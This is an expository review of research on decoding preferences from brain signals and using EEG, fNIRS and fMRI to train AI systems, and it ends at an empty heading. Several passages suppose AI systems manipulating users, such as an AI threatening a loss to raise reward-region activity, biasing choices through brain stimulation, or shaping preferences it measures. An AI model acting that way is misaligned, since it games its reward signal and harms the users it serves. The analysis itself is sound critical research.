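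To help an AI serve someone, a brain signal has to predict that person's choices. Levy and colleagues tested this on 12 people in 2011, and *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reanalyzed the data. Over about an hour in the scanner, participants saw each of 20 items, including CDs and lottery tickets, 11 times without choosing anything. Afterward they chose between the items in every possible pair, twice. The original analysis predicted that people would pick whichever item had produced more activity. This was right for 56% of choices overall and 83% of choices between the items furthest apart in the ranking by activity.

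The participants' first choices predicted their second choices far better than the brain data did. They changed their minds on only 9.3% of pairs, so predicting that they would repeat their first choice would have been right about 91% of the time. An item's price and Amazon star rating, which contain no information about the individual, predicted choices with 64.5–65.4% accuracy, compared with 57.9% and 60.3% for Webb and colleagues' improved models of the brain data. Combining the brain data with price and star ratings raised accuracy to 69.6–71.0%, so the scans contained some information that price and ratings lacked. Webb and colleagues did not compare the scans with asking people what they liked.

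Webb and colleagues also estimated how noisy the scans were. The error in the measured difference between two items had a standard deviation about 4.7 times that of the natural variability in people's choices. If someone picks one item over another 84% of the time, the items' values differ by one standard deviation of that natural variability. A scan would then put the two items in the right order with probability Φ(1/4.7), or about 58%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the error were purely random, reaching 84% would take about 22 times as much scanning (4.7²), or roughly 22 hours for 20 items. Webb and colleagues consider their estimate of the error an upper bound, but some of the error may come from measuring the wrong spot in the brain, which more scanning would not fix.

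Electrodes avoid some of this error by recording neurons directly. In *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, researchers trained software agents to make choices from such recordings. Some agents forecast the rest of a recording from its first part, which made their predictions more accurate early in a decision. An interface that acted on such a forecast might not leave its user time to change their mind, as with a speech decoder that sends words out early.

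In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013) preferred brain data to questions because people asked what they would hypothetically buy tend to overstate what they would pay and to favor options that seem virtuous. The researchers showed 100 snacks to people in a scanner without telling them that they would have to choose. They then gave each person a surprise set of 50 choices between pairs of snacks and carried out one of those choices. For each person, they fitted a model to 48 pairs, used it to predict the choices in the other two, and repeated this for different pairs.

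The predictions beat chance for just over half of the participants, and for those people they were right 68.2% of the time. That figure leaves out everyone for whom the method failed, and Webb and colleagues cite a rate of 61.3% from the 2014 version of the work. When a model's predicted probability of a choice rose by 10 percentage points, the actual frequency of that choice rose by about 8 points. Participants also rated how much they liked each snack, but Smith and colleagues did not test whether adding brain data to those ratings improved the predictions.

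These participants revealed something about their preferences without making a choice or answering a question. Both critics and supporters of brain-computer interfaces can cite this, because a device that worked the same way could learn what someone wanted while they were only browsing.

A decoder can also predict choices from activity that has little to do with value. In *Appearance Matters* (2012), Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues predicted with up to 61.2% accuracy which of two food packages people would choose. One of the regions they used was the middle occipital gyrus, which processes visual information. Activity there might show only that one package was more eye-catching.

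### Forecasting crowds better than individuals

Brain data has worked best for predicting what large numbers of other people will do. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people who were considering 36 documentary film projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Participants saw a picture from each project for two seconds and a description for six, then decided whether to contribute from a $5 allowance. The researchers carried out one randomly selected decision. After the scan, participants rated how much they liked each project, how likely it was to succeed and how it made them feel. Weeks later, the researchers checked which projects had reached their funding goals. They repeated the experiment with 32 other people and 36 projects.

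The table compares the accuracy of these predictions and those from the earlier experiments. Guessing at random between two equally common outcomes would be right 50% of the time.

| Experiment | What it predicted | Brain data | Other information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues' data, reanalyzed by Webb and colleagues | A person's choice between two items | 57.9–60.3% | 64.5–65.4% (price and star rating) | 69.6–71.0% |
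| Smith and colleagues | A person's choice between two snacks | 68.2% (successful models only) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Genevsky and colleagues, 2017 | A person's decision to fund a project | 57.8% | 86.4% (the person's ratings) | 85.7% |
| Genevsky and colleagues, 2017 | Whether a project reached its goal | 59.1% | 52.9% (participants' ratings and choices) | 56.5% |
| The same, repeated | Whether a project reached its goal | 61.1% | 55.8% (participants' choices and feelings) | 59.3% |

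Participants' ratings predicted whether they would fund a film far better than their brain scans did, and adding the scans to the ratings did not improve the prediction. But their brain activity predicted market outcomes better than their ratings and choices did. Activity in both the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted individual decisions, but only accumbens activity predicted market outcomes.

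The brain data predicted outcomes only slightly better than behavior did, and simple rules would have done as well or better. In the repeat experiment, 22 of the 36 projects failed, so predicting failure every time would also have been right 61.1% of the time. In the main experiment, 83% of projects with a picture of a face reached their goal, compared with 17% of those with a picture of a place and 50% of those with text. Judging by the picture alone would have been right for about 26 of the 36 projects, or 72%, although nobody knew that rule in advance. Accumbens activity still helped to predict the outcomes in both experiments after the researchers accounted for the type of picture, which is better evidence for the brain data than its small lead over behavior.

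Other researchers have reported similar forecasts for music sales, advertising and film revenues. The accumbens isn't always the best region to use. In one earlier study, medial prefrontal activity forecast how many people would call in response to health advertisements. A successful forecast also doesn't have to involve values. *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* (Stallen, Borg and Knutson, 2021) applied the same approach to share prices.

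### Transfer between people

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, offer a simple explanation for why brain activity might forecast a crowd better than choices do. They write the utility of option o to person i as

U_io = V_ao + V_io

V_ao is a quick emotional response that people share. V_io is particular to each person and includes their memories and circumstances. The paper links the shared part to the accumbens and the personal part to the medial prefrontal cortex, which becomes active slightly later. A small sample's choices contain a lot of V_io, which is noise when forecasting a crowd's behavior, while accumbens activity contains less of it.

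To test this, they used brain activity from laboratory samples of 40 people or fewer to forecast the crowdfunding choices of 2,956 internet users and the video choices of 992. They divided the internet users into quarters by how closely each user resembled the laboratory sample on six demographic measures. The table shows the share of the variation in the projects' or videos' popularity that each kind of laboratory data explained.

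| Internet users | Laboratory choices | Laboratory brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding, most similar quarter | 19% | 21% |
| Crowdfunding, least similar quarter | 8% | 23% |
| Videos, most similar quarter | 0.4% | 19% |
| Videos, least similar quarter | 4% | 23% |

Brain activity forecast the choices of dissimilar people as well as those of similar people. In the crowdfunding experiment, laboratory choices forecast the most similar group's choices nearly as well as brain data did, but they did worse for dissimilar people. In the video experiment, laboratory choices were nearly useless for everyone, so that experiment provides little evidence about whether similarity matters. Accumbens responses to the same project or video varied less from person to person than medial prefrontal responses did.

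This kind of transfer is not what an AI would need to serve an individual. Ann and Ben might have the same quick response to a picture of a cigarette and differ mostly in the personal part, V_io. Knutson and Genevsky (2018) suggest that the later, integrative processes also make one person's choices consistent. If so, the activity most relevant to someone's considered values transfers least well from other people's brains.

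A few results show more directly that a decoder trained on some people can predict a little about the choices of others. In the 2017 crowdfunding experiment, the researchers trained a whole-brain decoder on all but one of the participants and used it to predict the decisions of the person left out. It was right 58.7% of the time, about as accurate as the decoder that used a few chosen regions and was trained on everyone's data. Smith and colleagues also predicted the choices of new groups of people, accurately enough that they considered the approach feasible. The crowdfunding researchers scanned each person in a single session, so they didn't test whether a decoder trained one day would still work the next.

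Transfer between people matters more for persuasion. Genevsky and colleagues estimate that 20 to 25 people are enough for forecasts of this kind. A company or an AI could therefore test messages on a small panel in scanners and send the most effective ones to millions of other people. Refusing to wear a headset would not protect them. But the forecasts are still so weak that testing the messages online might work better and cost less.

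### Whether the brain computes values at all

The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not compute economic values by default. Many neurons respond more to options that people prefer, but those neurons could be tracking something that usually goes along with value, such as how much attention an option gets. People can also choose without putting options on a common scale. They can use rules of thumb, such as buying the cheapest brand, or learn which action to take in a situation without learning what each outcome is worth, as when someone buys cigarettes by rote.

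Webb and colleagues' results count somewhat against this view. They measured the response to each item separately, up to an hour apart. Even so, the larger the difference between two responses, the less likely people were to switch their choice the second time, as one would expect if the brain put all the items on one scale. But attention could produce the same pattern if people paid more attention to items they liked, so the result doesn't settle the dispute.

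If the brain computes values, it may construct them during the choice instead of retrieving stored ones. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* compared fixed values measured earlier with values that the researchers revised based on people's choices during the experiment. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the revised values more closely. An AI reading this signal would therefore record a preference as it formed. If the AI also decided which options to show and in what order, it might be measuring a preference that it had helped to create.

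A decoder might predict snack choices equally well whether or not Hayden and Niv are right, but their argument affects what an AI can conclude from its output. If the brain uses one scale for everything, a decoder calibrated on snacks might also work for jobs or laws. If the brain uses different rules in different situations, that calibration applies only to snacks. The decoder would still produce a number when someone read about a proposed law, and the AI couldn't tell from the number alone that it was meaningless.

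### Other causes of the same activity

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack has long warned against reverse inference, which means inferring a person's mental state from activity in a particular brain region. Such an inference is reliable only if other mental states rarely activate that region. Suppose a region is active 70% of the time when a user approves of an answer and 30% of the time when they don't. If the user approves of half the answers, they approve in 70% of the cases where the region is active. If they approve of only one answer in ten, that share falls to 21%.

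The regions in the value system also have other roles. *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity* (Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack, 2017) combined 466 experiments and found that part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex belongs to both the value network and the default mode network, which is more active when people are not working on a task. Mind-wandering might therefore look like satisfaction. The same region is active when people think about what others are thinking, according to *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness*, a study of propaganda videos made by the Islamic State group. That study also notes that other people's opinions can change responses in reward regions. Activity in those regions helped predict how persuasive viewers found the videos, so a strong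 reward response does not guarantee that a message is good for the person watching it.

Parts of the striatum can also become more active at the prospect of something bad. In one common task, a cue tells people that they could win or lose money, and they then have to press a button quickly to get the win or avoid the loss. Bartra and colleagues found 11 studies of this or a similar task that reported more activity before worse outcomes, 9 of them in the same part of the right striatum. An AI trained to raise activity there might succeed by threatening its user with a loss.

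Poldrack's warning applies less to a decoder that researchers have tested directly on new choices, as Smith and colleagues did. They could count how often the decoder was right, so they did not have to assume what activity in any region meant. But such a test covers only situations like those in the experiment, and a decoder that worked in a scanner could fail when its user was worried, distracted or with other people.

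### Wanting and liking

Even a signal that comes from motivation can be a poor guide to what is good for someone. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, the pull that a reward exerts, from liking, the pleasure it gives. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger that the striatum depends on, stop seeking food and would starve without help. They still lick their lips when researchers put sugar water in their mouths, so they seem to like it without wanting it. People with an addiction can show the opposite pattern, craving a drug more and more without enjoying it more. Berridge has suggested that electrodes in the brain's supposed pleasure centers may produce more wanting than pleasure.

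Accumbens activity, the best predictor in the crowdfunding experiments, seems to at least partly measure wanting. In *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices*, people saw cues they had learned to associate with particular rewards, and then tended to choose the reward that matched the cue. Those with a stronger accumbens response to the cues were more easily swayed by them, even after the researchers accounted for how much the rewards differed in pleasantness.

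An AI that treated accumbens activity as a measure of Ben's values would conclude that he values cigarettes highly, and it would get its strongest readings by showing him cigarette packs. Measuring liking would be better, since it might reveal that he no longer enjoys smoking much, but it still wouldn't be enough to show what someone values. A person might enjoy smoking as much as Ann does and still want to quit for the sake of their children. Wanting to quit is a judgment about one's own wants and pleasures, and none of the experiments described here tried to decode such a judgment.

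### The distance from snacks to the future

The choices in these experiments were small, familiar and quick. People picked a snack, or spent a few dollars after looking at a film project for eight seconds. People's views about how society should use AI, or what they owe to later generations, involve unfamiliar outcomes, long periods and conflicts between principles. Many people haven't decided what they think about such questions, so there may be no settled preference for a decoder to find.

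The most relevant experiment is discouraging. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* reports brain scans of people considering four categories of goods, including proposals to protect the environment. Across all four categories combined, activity in the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with people's preferences, as it usually does, but the ordinary goods could produce that result by themselves. For the environmental proposals alone, the values people stated did not correlate with activity in these areas.

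One explanation is that people misreport how much they would pay to protect the environment, so the scans had no accurate answers to match. Another is that the brain handles such questions differently from purchases. Some evidence suggests that the brain uses different regions for different kinds of choices, even more ordinary ones. Basavaraj, Reimann and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal blood oxygenation predicts choices about everyday consumer experiences*, found that the ventral striatum and insula helped to predict risky choices about money, while the hippocampus, which is important for memory, predicted risky choices about experiences. On either explanation, developers could not trust a decoder trained on purchases to measure how much people value the environment.

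Smith and colleagues defend this kind of extrapolation in principle. They point out that economists routinely predict choices nobody has observed, and argue that if a relationship between brain activity and choice held across a wide enough range of situations, it would be reasonable to rely on it in new ones. So far, the situations studied have mostly involved food, consumer goods, small gambles and entertainment. Extending the range to values about the future would also require some cases where researchers already knew the right answer. They could check a decoder of snack preferences by letting people choose a snack, but to check a decoder of people's views on what they owe later generations, they would probably have to ask people to think carefully about the question and report their conclusions.

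## Experiments that train AI systems on brain signals

Researchers who train AI systems on brain signals have mostly chosen tasks with a known right answer, such as finding the way through a maze, which avoids the problem of checking whether a decoder reads values correctly. They test whether a person's brain activity helps an AI system learn the task faster. Many use the error-related potential, a brief change in the EEG when someone makes a mistake or sees a machine make one.

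### From a brain response to a reward

Error-related potentials are automatic, so an observer can give feedback without pressing anything or even deciding to respond. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, add that they follow mistakes people see, hear or feel, and that monkeys' brains produce similar signals. Turning them into training takes five steps:

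1. **Record.** A person in an EEG cap watches an AI system act, and software notes the time of each action. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the system acted every 1.5 seconds.
2. **Calibrate.** The researchers show the person some actions that they already know to be right or wrong. They filter noise out of the EEG, cut out the second or so around each action, and train a decoder to tell the two kinds of response apart.
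3. **Decode.** For each new action, the decoder estimates the probability p that the person saw a mistake.
4. **Convert.** A formula turns p into a reward.
5. **Update.** A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the system's behavior so that it earns more reward.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use a simple formula for the fourth step:

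r_total = r_env + α(0.5 − p)

Here r_env is the ordinary reward for the task, such as points for delivering an object and penalties for collisions, and α sets how much the brain signal counts. If α is 0.3, an action that the decoder rates as 90% likely to be a mistake loses 0.12 points, and one rated as 20% likely gains 0.09. At 50%, the reward stays the same.

The extra term helps when ordinary rewards are rare. A robot rewarded only for delivering an object may take thousands of steps without earning anything, whereas the brain signal provides a score for every movement.

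Brain signals differ between people and change over time, so decoders need repeated calibration. A decoder that worked last week may work badly today. In *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list frequent recalibration among the unsolved problems of BCIs.

Even with better calibration, an error-related potential would show only that an action looked wrong to the observer, who may be mistaken. If an AI system found a better route than the one the observer had in mind, the observer's brain might respond as if to an error, and training would teach the system to avoid that route. This problem hardly matters in a simple maze but would matter for a system more capable than its observer.

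### Robots and games

In 2010, Iturrate and colleagues used EEG responses as rewards for a robot that learned by trial and error. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reviews this and other early work. In 2017, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues used error-related potentials to correct a robot's choices in real time. A person watched the robot choose between two options, and if the decoder detected one of these potentials, the robot switched to the other option. Detecting an error was enough to identify the right choice because there were only two options.

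Xu and colleagues tried harder tasks. Five people watched a program play three games, in which it had to move a cursor to a target, catch a falling egg, or find its way through a maze. The decoder did best on the maze, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.89, meaning that if it were given one brain response to a mistake and one to a correct move, it would tell which was which 89% of the time. Its AUC was 0.83 on the egg game and 0.77 on the cursor game. A decoder calibrated on the egg game still reached 0.81 on the maze, so researchers may be able to calibrate a decoder on a game they have solved and use it on one they haven't.

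Asking for feedback on every move during training took about 2,070 brain responses per person. Xu and colleagues did better with about 506 by showing each person 20 sample runs through the maze before training began and fitting a reward function to the responses. They report that training was 2.25 times as fast overall as without human feedback. Their method is also a small example of training on brain responses recorded in advance.

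Xu and colleagues also argue that brain signals work better than buttons. They asked online workers to label each move in a maze game as right or wrong. At 1.5 seconds per move, the workers correctly labeled 74% of the good moves and 53% of the mistakes, excluding trials where a worker labeled fewer than half the moves. At half a second per move, these figures fell to 56% and 22%. In a separate analysis of 12 people, the EEG decoder correctly labeled 70% of the good moves and 73% of the mistakes.

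This is weak evidence against buttons because the two groups were different people working in different conditions. An online worker may pay less attention than someone wearing an EEG cap in a laboratory. Most workers also said they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds per move, or longer, to label everything correctly. A program learning a simple game could wait that long.

### What a decoder's errors cost

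Suppose an unhurried button press is right 95% of the time and a decoder is right 75% of the time, for good moves and mistakes alike. To make up for the decoder's errors, the person could watch the same move n times, where n is odd, and software could take the majority verdict. If the errors are independent, that verdict is right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2

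where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k viewings out of n.

| Viewings of the same move | Chance that the majority verdict is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 7 | 93% |
| 9 | 95% |

So the person would have to watch a move nine times to give as much certainty as one button press. At 1.5 seconds per viewing, that takes 13.5 seconds, compared with perhaps 3 seconds for the press. If a chatbot developer wanted 100,000 judgments of answers that each took 10 seconds to read, it would need about 280 hours of people's time with a button and about 2,500 hours with the decoder.

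In practice a learning algorithm pools evidence from many similar moves, so nobody has to watch the same one nine times. But it still has to average out the same noise, and more examples won't help if the decoder consistently misses some kind of mistake. Xu and colleagues' decoder missed some kinds more often than others, detecting 77% of the mistakes where the program made a wrong move and 72% of those where it wrongly stayed put.

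The signal also becomes less useful as the program improves. With Xu and colleagues' figures of 70% and 73%, about 38% of the errors the decoder reports are actual mistakes when the program gets one move in five wrong, but only 11% are when it gets one in twenty wrong. Xu and colleagues dealt with unreliable feedback partly by steadily reducing its weight during training.

Kim and colleagues tested how much weight to give the brain signal. Their simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles:

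| Weight of the brain signal (α) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (no brain signal) | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

At the highest weight, the arm had the fewest collisions but became so cautious that it did worse than with no brain signal. Success rates varied widely at every weight, with standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points, so the small differences between neighboring weights mean little.

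*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a related master's thesis, reports a larger gain. Late in training, the robot arm never succeeded with only rare rewards, succeeded 39% of the time when it also got EEG rewards, and succeeded 54% of the time with detailed rewards designed by hand. In the thesis, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best, so the right weight seems to depend on the setup.

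Both projects replayed EEG from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment. Nobody watched the simulated arms learn, so the recordings could not contain judgments of the arms' movements. For the recordings to guide an arm, something else would have to match error responses to the arm's mistakes, and it would need to know which movements were mistakes. The projects are therefore better evidence that an algorithm can learn from noisy feedback than that a robot learned something new from a person's brain signals.

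### Slower signals and surprised drivers

fNIRS is too slow to show the response to a single quick mistake. A group at Tufts University instead used it to track how well a program was doing over several seconds. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded 25 people who watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. In the watching sessions, the researchers deliberately made the program switch between playing well and playing badly.

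The decoder's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.67 for telling good performance from bad (guessing would score 0.50) and 0.46 for telling apart three levels of performance (guessing would score 0.33). For people who were not in the calibration data, the two-level scores were only 0.44 to 0.54. Recalibrating with a fifth of the new person's data raised them to between 0.52 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. Some participants called watching the lander and Flappy Bird "boring", which could be a problem for any method that relies on spontaneous reactions.

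Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, then used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot arm. These recordings did belong to the movements the arm learned from. The researchers tried adding the decoder's output in three places:

- Adding it to the reward for each movement made almost no difference.
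- Using it to decide which past movements the algorithm should study most helped a little.
- Adding it to the algorithm's estimate of how much future reward a movement would lead to helped most.

The brain signal helped most at the start of training and gave no benefit once the arm was succeeding more than about 20% of the time. When the researchers corrupted the decoder's output, the gains shrank, which suggests that the output caused them.

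But the decoder had learned to predict labels that came from the experiment's own design and from programs already good at the task. The arm could have learned from those labels directly, without brain signals. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the labels may not match what participants thought of the arm, and it does not compare fNIRS with other kinds of human feedback.

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 20 people driving in virtual reality behind a car that braked without warning. They looked for the P3, a peak in brain activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after something surprising, which grows when a task takes more effort. They then trained a program to predict from images of the road whether a strong P3 response would follow, and it was right 82% of the time.

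A self-driving program learned to avoid situations in which this second program predicted a strong response. The self-driving program therefore needed no EEG during its own training, which makes the method much easier to scale up. Donoso's proposal for chatbots might also need a second program to predict responses.

For comparison, the researchers trained another self-driving program on the choices of three people, who spent about 10 hours comparing 2,000 pairs of two-second driving clips. Over five training runs, the program trained with the EEG method averaged 79 on a 100-point driving score in the braking task, and the one trained on people's choices averaged 66. In a left-turn task, the averages were 57 and 49. The standard deviations in the braking task were 31 and 39, so the 13-point lead could easily be due to chance.

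Even if the EEG program's lead were reliable, it would not mean that the program had learned what people approve of. Drivers can be surprised by a harmless event, and can put a lot of effort into a maneuver they are glad to make. Avoiding surprise and effort is a good rule for following a car that brakes suddenly, but a direct measure of the time left before a collision might work just as well.

### Models tuned to resemble brain activity

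Brain data can also train an AI system without rewarding it for people's reactions. In brain-tuning, researchers play the same speech to a person in an fMRI scanner and to a speech model, a program trained on audio. They add an output to the model that predicts the person's brain activity and measure how far off it is. A common measure of the error is

L_brain = (1/V) × Σ (ŷ_v − y_v)²

where V is the number of points in the brain image, y_v is the recorded activity at point v and ŷ_v is the prediction. An algorithm then adjusts the model to reduce this error. Developers can also add L_brain, multiplied by a weight, to the error on the model's ordinary task, so that it learns both at once.

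Moussa, Toneva and colleagues tested brain-tuning in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024). The tuned models predicted activity in the brain's language areas better while relying less on simple features of the sound. They also did better on several speech tasks, including some that depended on meaning. This is good evidence that models can learn something useful from brain recordings.

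Later work has mostly aimed to predict brain activity better. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that tuning a language model on fMRI also helped it predict recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, so the tuning taught the model something about brain activity itself, not only about how scanners measure it. *RABBiT* (2026) uses brain-tuning to predict the brain's response to speech with little or no new data.

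Researchers in this field call a close match between a model and brain recordings "brain alignment". The term is unfortunate, because a model can match the brain closely without sharing anyone's values. For example, a model could learn to predict how a listener's brain processes the words and grammar of a racist speech without learning whether the speech persuaded or disgusted the listener.

Mineault and colleagues expect more from tuning AI systems on brain data. If a model represented the world more as people do, it might learn from fewer examples, behave more sensibly in unfamiliar situations, and be better at doing what people mean when their instructions are ambiguous. But the researchers describe many of the proposals they review as embryonic, and they prefer methods that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. So far, brain-tuning has improved speech understanding, which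 is a gain in capability rather than safety.

They have other reasons for not wanting to copy whole minds. People can be manipulated, and even a faithful copy of a good person might behave differently if given different inputs. They point out that identical twins can lead very different lives.

Brain-tuning's feasibility depends partly on how much data it needs, which Mineault and colleagues consider part of evaluating any such proposal. At an ordinary speaking speed of 150 words a minute, an hour in a scanner covers 9,000 words. A million hours would cover 9 billion, while developers train large language models on trillions. Brain data can therefore only adjust a model that has already learned from text or audio, which is why Donoso would save it for a few especially valuable training steps.

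### Whether any of this concerns values

None of these experiments shows that brain signals made an AI system act more in line with people's values. In the robot and game experiments, the signals sped up progress toward goals that the experimenters had chosen. If an observer had agreed to help a robot steal a wallet, the observer would presumably produce error-related potentials when the robot dropped it, and those signals would help the robot get better at stealing.

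Kim's thesis comes a little closer, because it suggests that EEG could teach a robot to keep a comfortable distance from obstacles, which many people prefer even if it makes the path longer. But the thesis measured success against a path chosen in advance, and the replayed EEG could not have shown how much distance anyone wanted.

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* describes the best attempt to decode what people want. Ten people each looked at 130 computer-generated images and said whether each one satisfied them. The best EEG decoder matched their answers 81% of the time. When it detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the written request and the image generator made a new image. With one generator, the share of requests that ended in a satisfactory image rose from 39% to 80%.

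Much of this gain could come from having more attempts. If each attempt independently had a 39% chance of satisfying the person, at least one of three would succeed 77% of the time. The experiment compared the final images only with the first ones, so it doesn't show whether using EEG worked better than revising every image or asking people to press a button. The researchers also left out images that people rated differently when asked again, which removed the cases where people were least sure what they wanted. The system learned nothing, because the image generator and the language model stayed the same throughout.

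| Experiment | People recorded | What the decoder detected | Where the right answers came from | Compared with ratings or button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 5 (12 in one analysis) | Mistakes in games | The games | Yes, by other people |
| Kim; Kim and colleagues | 12, in an older experiment | Robot errors | The older experiment | No |
| Santaniello and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | 25; 21 | How well a program performed | The experiment's design and good programs | No |
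| Zhuang and colleagues | 20 | Surprise and effort | The size of the EEG response | Yes, by three other people |
| EEG and image generation | 10 | Satisfaction with an image | The participants | No |

Only the image experiment calibrated its decoder on participants' own opinions. Most of the training experiments used stored recordings, so the AI could not raise its score by tampering with people's preferences. Those experiments provide no evidence about how likely such tampering is.

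### Cheaper signals

Brain signals also have to be useful enough to justify collecting them. The obvious alternative is a rating on a screen, which *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists among the most common ways to collect feedback on robots. The review also describes how people can correct a robot or demonstrate what it should do, and notes that researchers can combine these methods.

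Santaniello and colleagues cite research in which AI systems learned better from feedback with a wider range of scores. Someone who can press one of two buttons can usually also give a rating from 1 to 10, but the Tufts decoders had trouble going from two levels to three. In the 2026 experiment, the three-level decoder was generally the least helpful. Steven Byrnes's idea of reading 15 reactions at once is still far beyond decoders like these.

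Eye movements are another signal that is easy to collect. Zhuang and colleagues mention work that uses predicted gaze to reward language models. They argue that EEG adds information that gaze doesn't capture, because people can pay attention to an object without looking directly at it. They also recorded their drivers' gaze, and used it to discard trials in which the drivers were not looking at the car ahead. Training a self-driving program on gaze would have tested their argument, but they did not do this.

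The P3 reflects surprise and mental effort, and pupils widen with both, so a camera might capture some of the same information as the EEG cap. None of the training experiments compared brain signals with pupil size, so there is no good reason yet to think that a developer who wants a rough measure of surprise needs access to the brain.

The case for using brain signals is stronger when people can't give feedback in other ways. A person who cannot move or speak may be unable to press a button, and a fast-moving robot may do several things before anyone can rate the first. In both cases, even a decoder that is right 75% of the time could be well worth using.

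For everyone else, a fair test would have the same people train one AI system with detailed ratings and another with ratings and brain signals, spending the same total time on each, including calibration. The test should include answers that are pleasant at first but bad on reflection, such as flattery or a confidently stated mistake. A week later, after the participants had checked the answers, the researchers could ask them which system they would rather keep.

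## Experiments that change preferences and choices

Other researchers have deliberately changed what animals and people choose, with methods ranging from electrodes in the brain to ordinary conversation. Their results help show what an interface could do to its user and how much an AI could influence people without one.

### Current in the orbitofrontal cortex

The orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, contains neurons that fire more when an animal sees an option it values more, but this doesn't prove that the firing affects the animal's choice. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020), Ballesta, Shi and colleagues tested whether it does by passing current through the area while monkeys chose between two juices. Colored squares on a screen showed the type and amount of each juice, and the monkey chose by looking at one of the offers.

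Neurons that respond to one juice sit among neurons that respond to the other, so any current excites both. The researchers got around this by using a known property of these neurons, which is that they spread their firing over the range of values on offer in a session. If the range is wide, the same extra firing represents more value. A small current should therefore favor the juice with the wider range:

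δρ = (δr / Δr) × (ΔV_A − ΔV_B) / u_B

Here ρ is the number of squares of juice B the monkey treats as equal to one square of juice A, and δρ is how much the current changes it. The current adds δr to the firing of each group of neurons, which has a full range of Δr. ΔV_A and ΔV_B are the ranges of value on offer for the two juices, and u_B is the value of one square of B. Suppose offers of A are worth 0 to 10 squares of B, offers of B range from 0 to 4 squares, and the current adds 5% of the neurons' firing range. The current then raises the value of A by 0.5 squares of B and the value of B by 0.2, so the monkey wants 0.3 more squares of B in exchange for a square of A.

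Two monkeys took part in 97 sessions of about 500 trials each. A current of 50 microamps flowed for one second in about half the trials, chosen at random. In both monkeys, choices tended to shift toward the juice with the wider range, as the formula predicts. The monkeys also chose faster during stimulation, as if both juices seemed more valuable. But the size of the shift varied a lot between sessions. Its correlation with the difference in ranges was at least 0.34, so that difference may have explained as little as about 12% of the variation.

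Currents of 100 microamps or more mostly interfered with choosing. A current this strong, delivered while the screen showed one juice, made the monkey more likely to pick the other. When the current came late enough to overlap with the monkey's comparison of the juices, choices also became more erratic. The follow-up paper *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) found that weak stimulation could disrupt this comparison without changing the value of either offer.

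Controlling the options can partly make up for an electrode that excites the neurons for both of them. In 33 cases, Ballesta's team ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and the electrode in the same place, changing only the amounts on offer. As the ranges of those amounts changed, the bias tended to shift toward the juice with the wider range. In principle, an AI that controlled both the current and the options could therefore bias choices toward either one.

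Neuroscientists disagree about how much the orbitofrontal cortex matters for choice. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off part of it in rats and found no change in how the rats chose between goods. The inactivation did affect their performance in a test of how long they would keep working for a reward, so it had worked. An earlier experiment on a neighboring part also found no change in choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the evidence from such experiments as conflicting and notes that disturbing several other regions also changes decisions.

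Rats and monkeys may differ. An electrical current in this area could also bias a choice that the brain can make without the area. Biasing the choice would be enough for an AI trying to influence its user.

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, who supervised the monkey experiments, thinks people use the same circuit to choose investments, election candidates and probably even spouses, according to WashU Medicine. The experiments tested only choices of juice. In brain scans of people considering environmental proposals, the usual value areas did not track what people said, which is a reason to doubt that one circuit handles every kind of choice.

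### Stimulating the reward system

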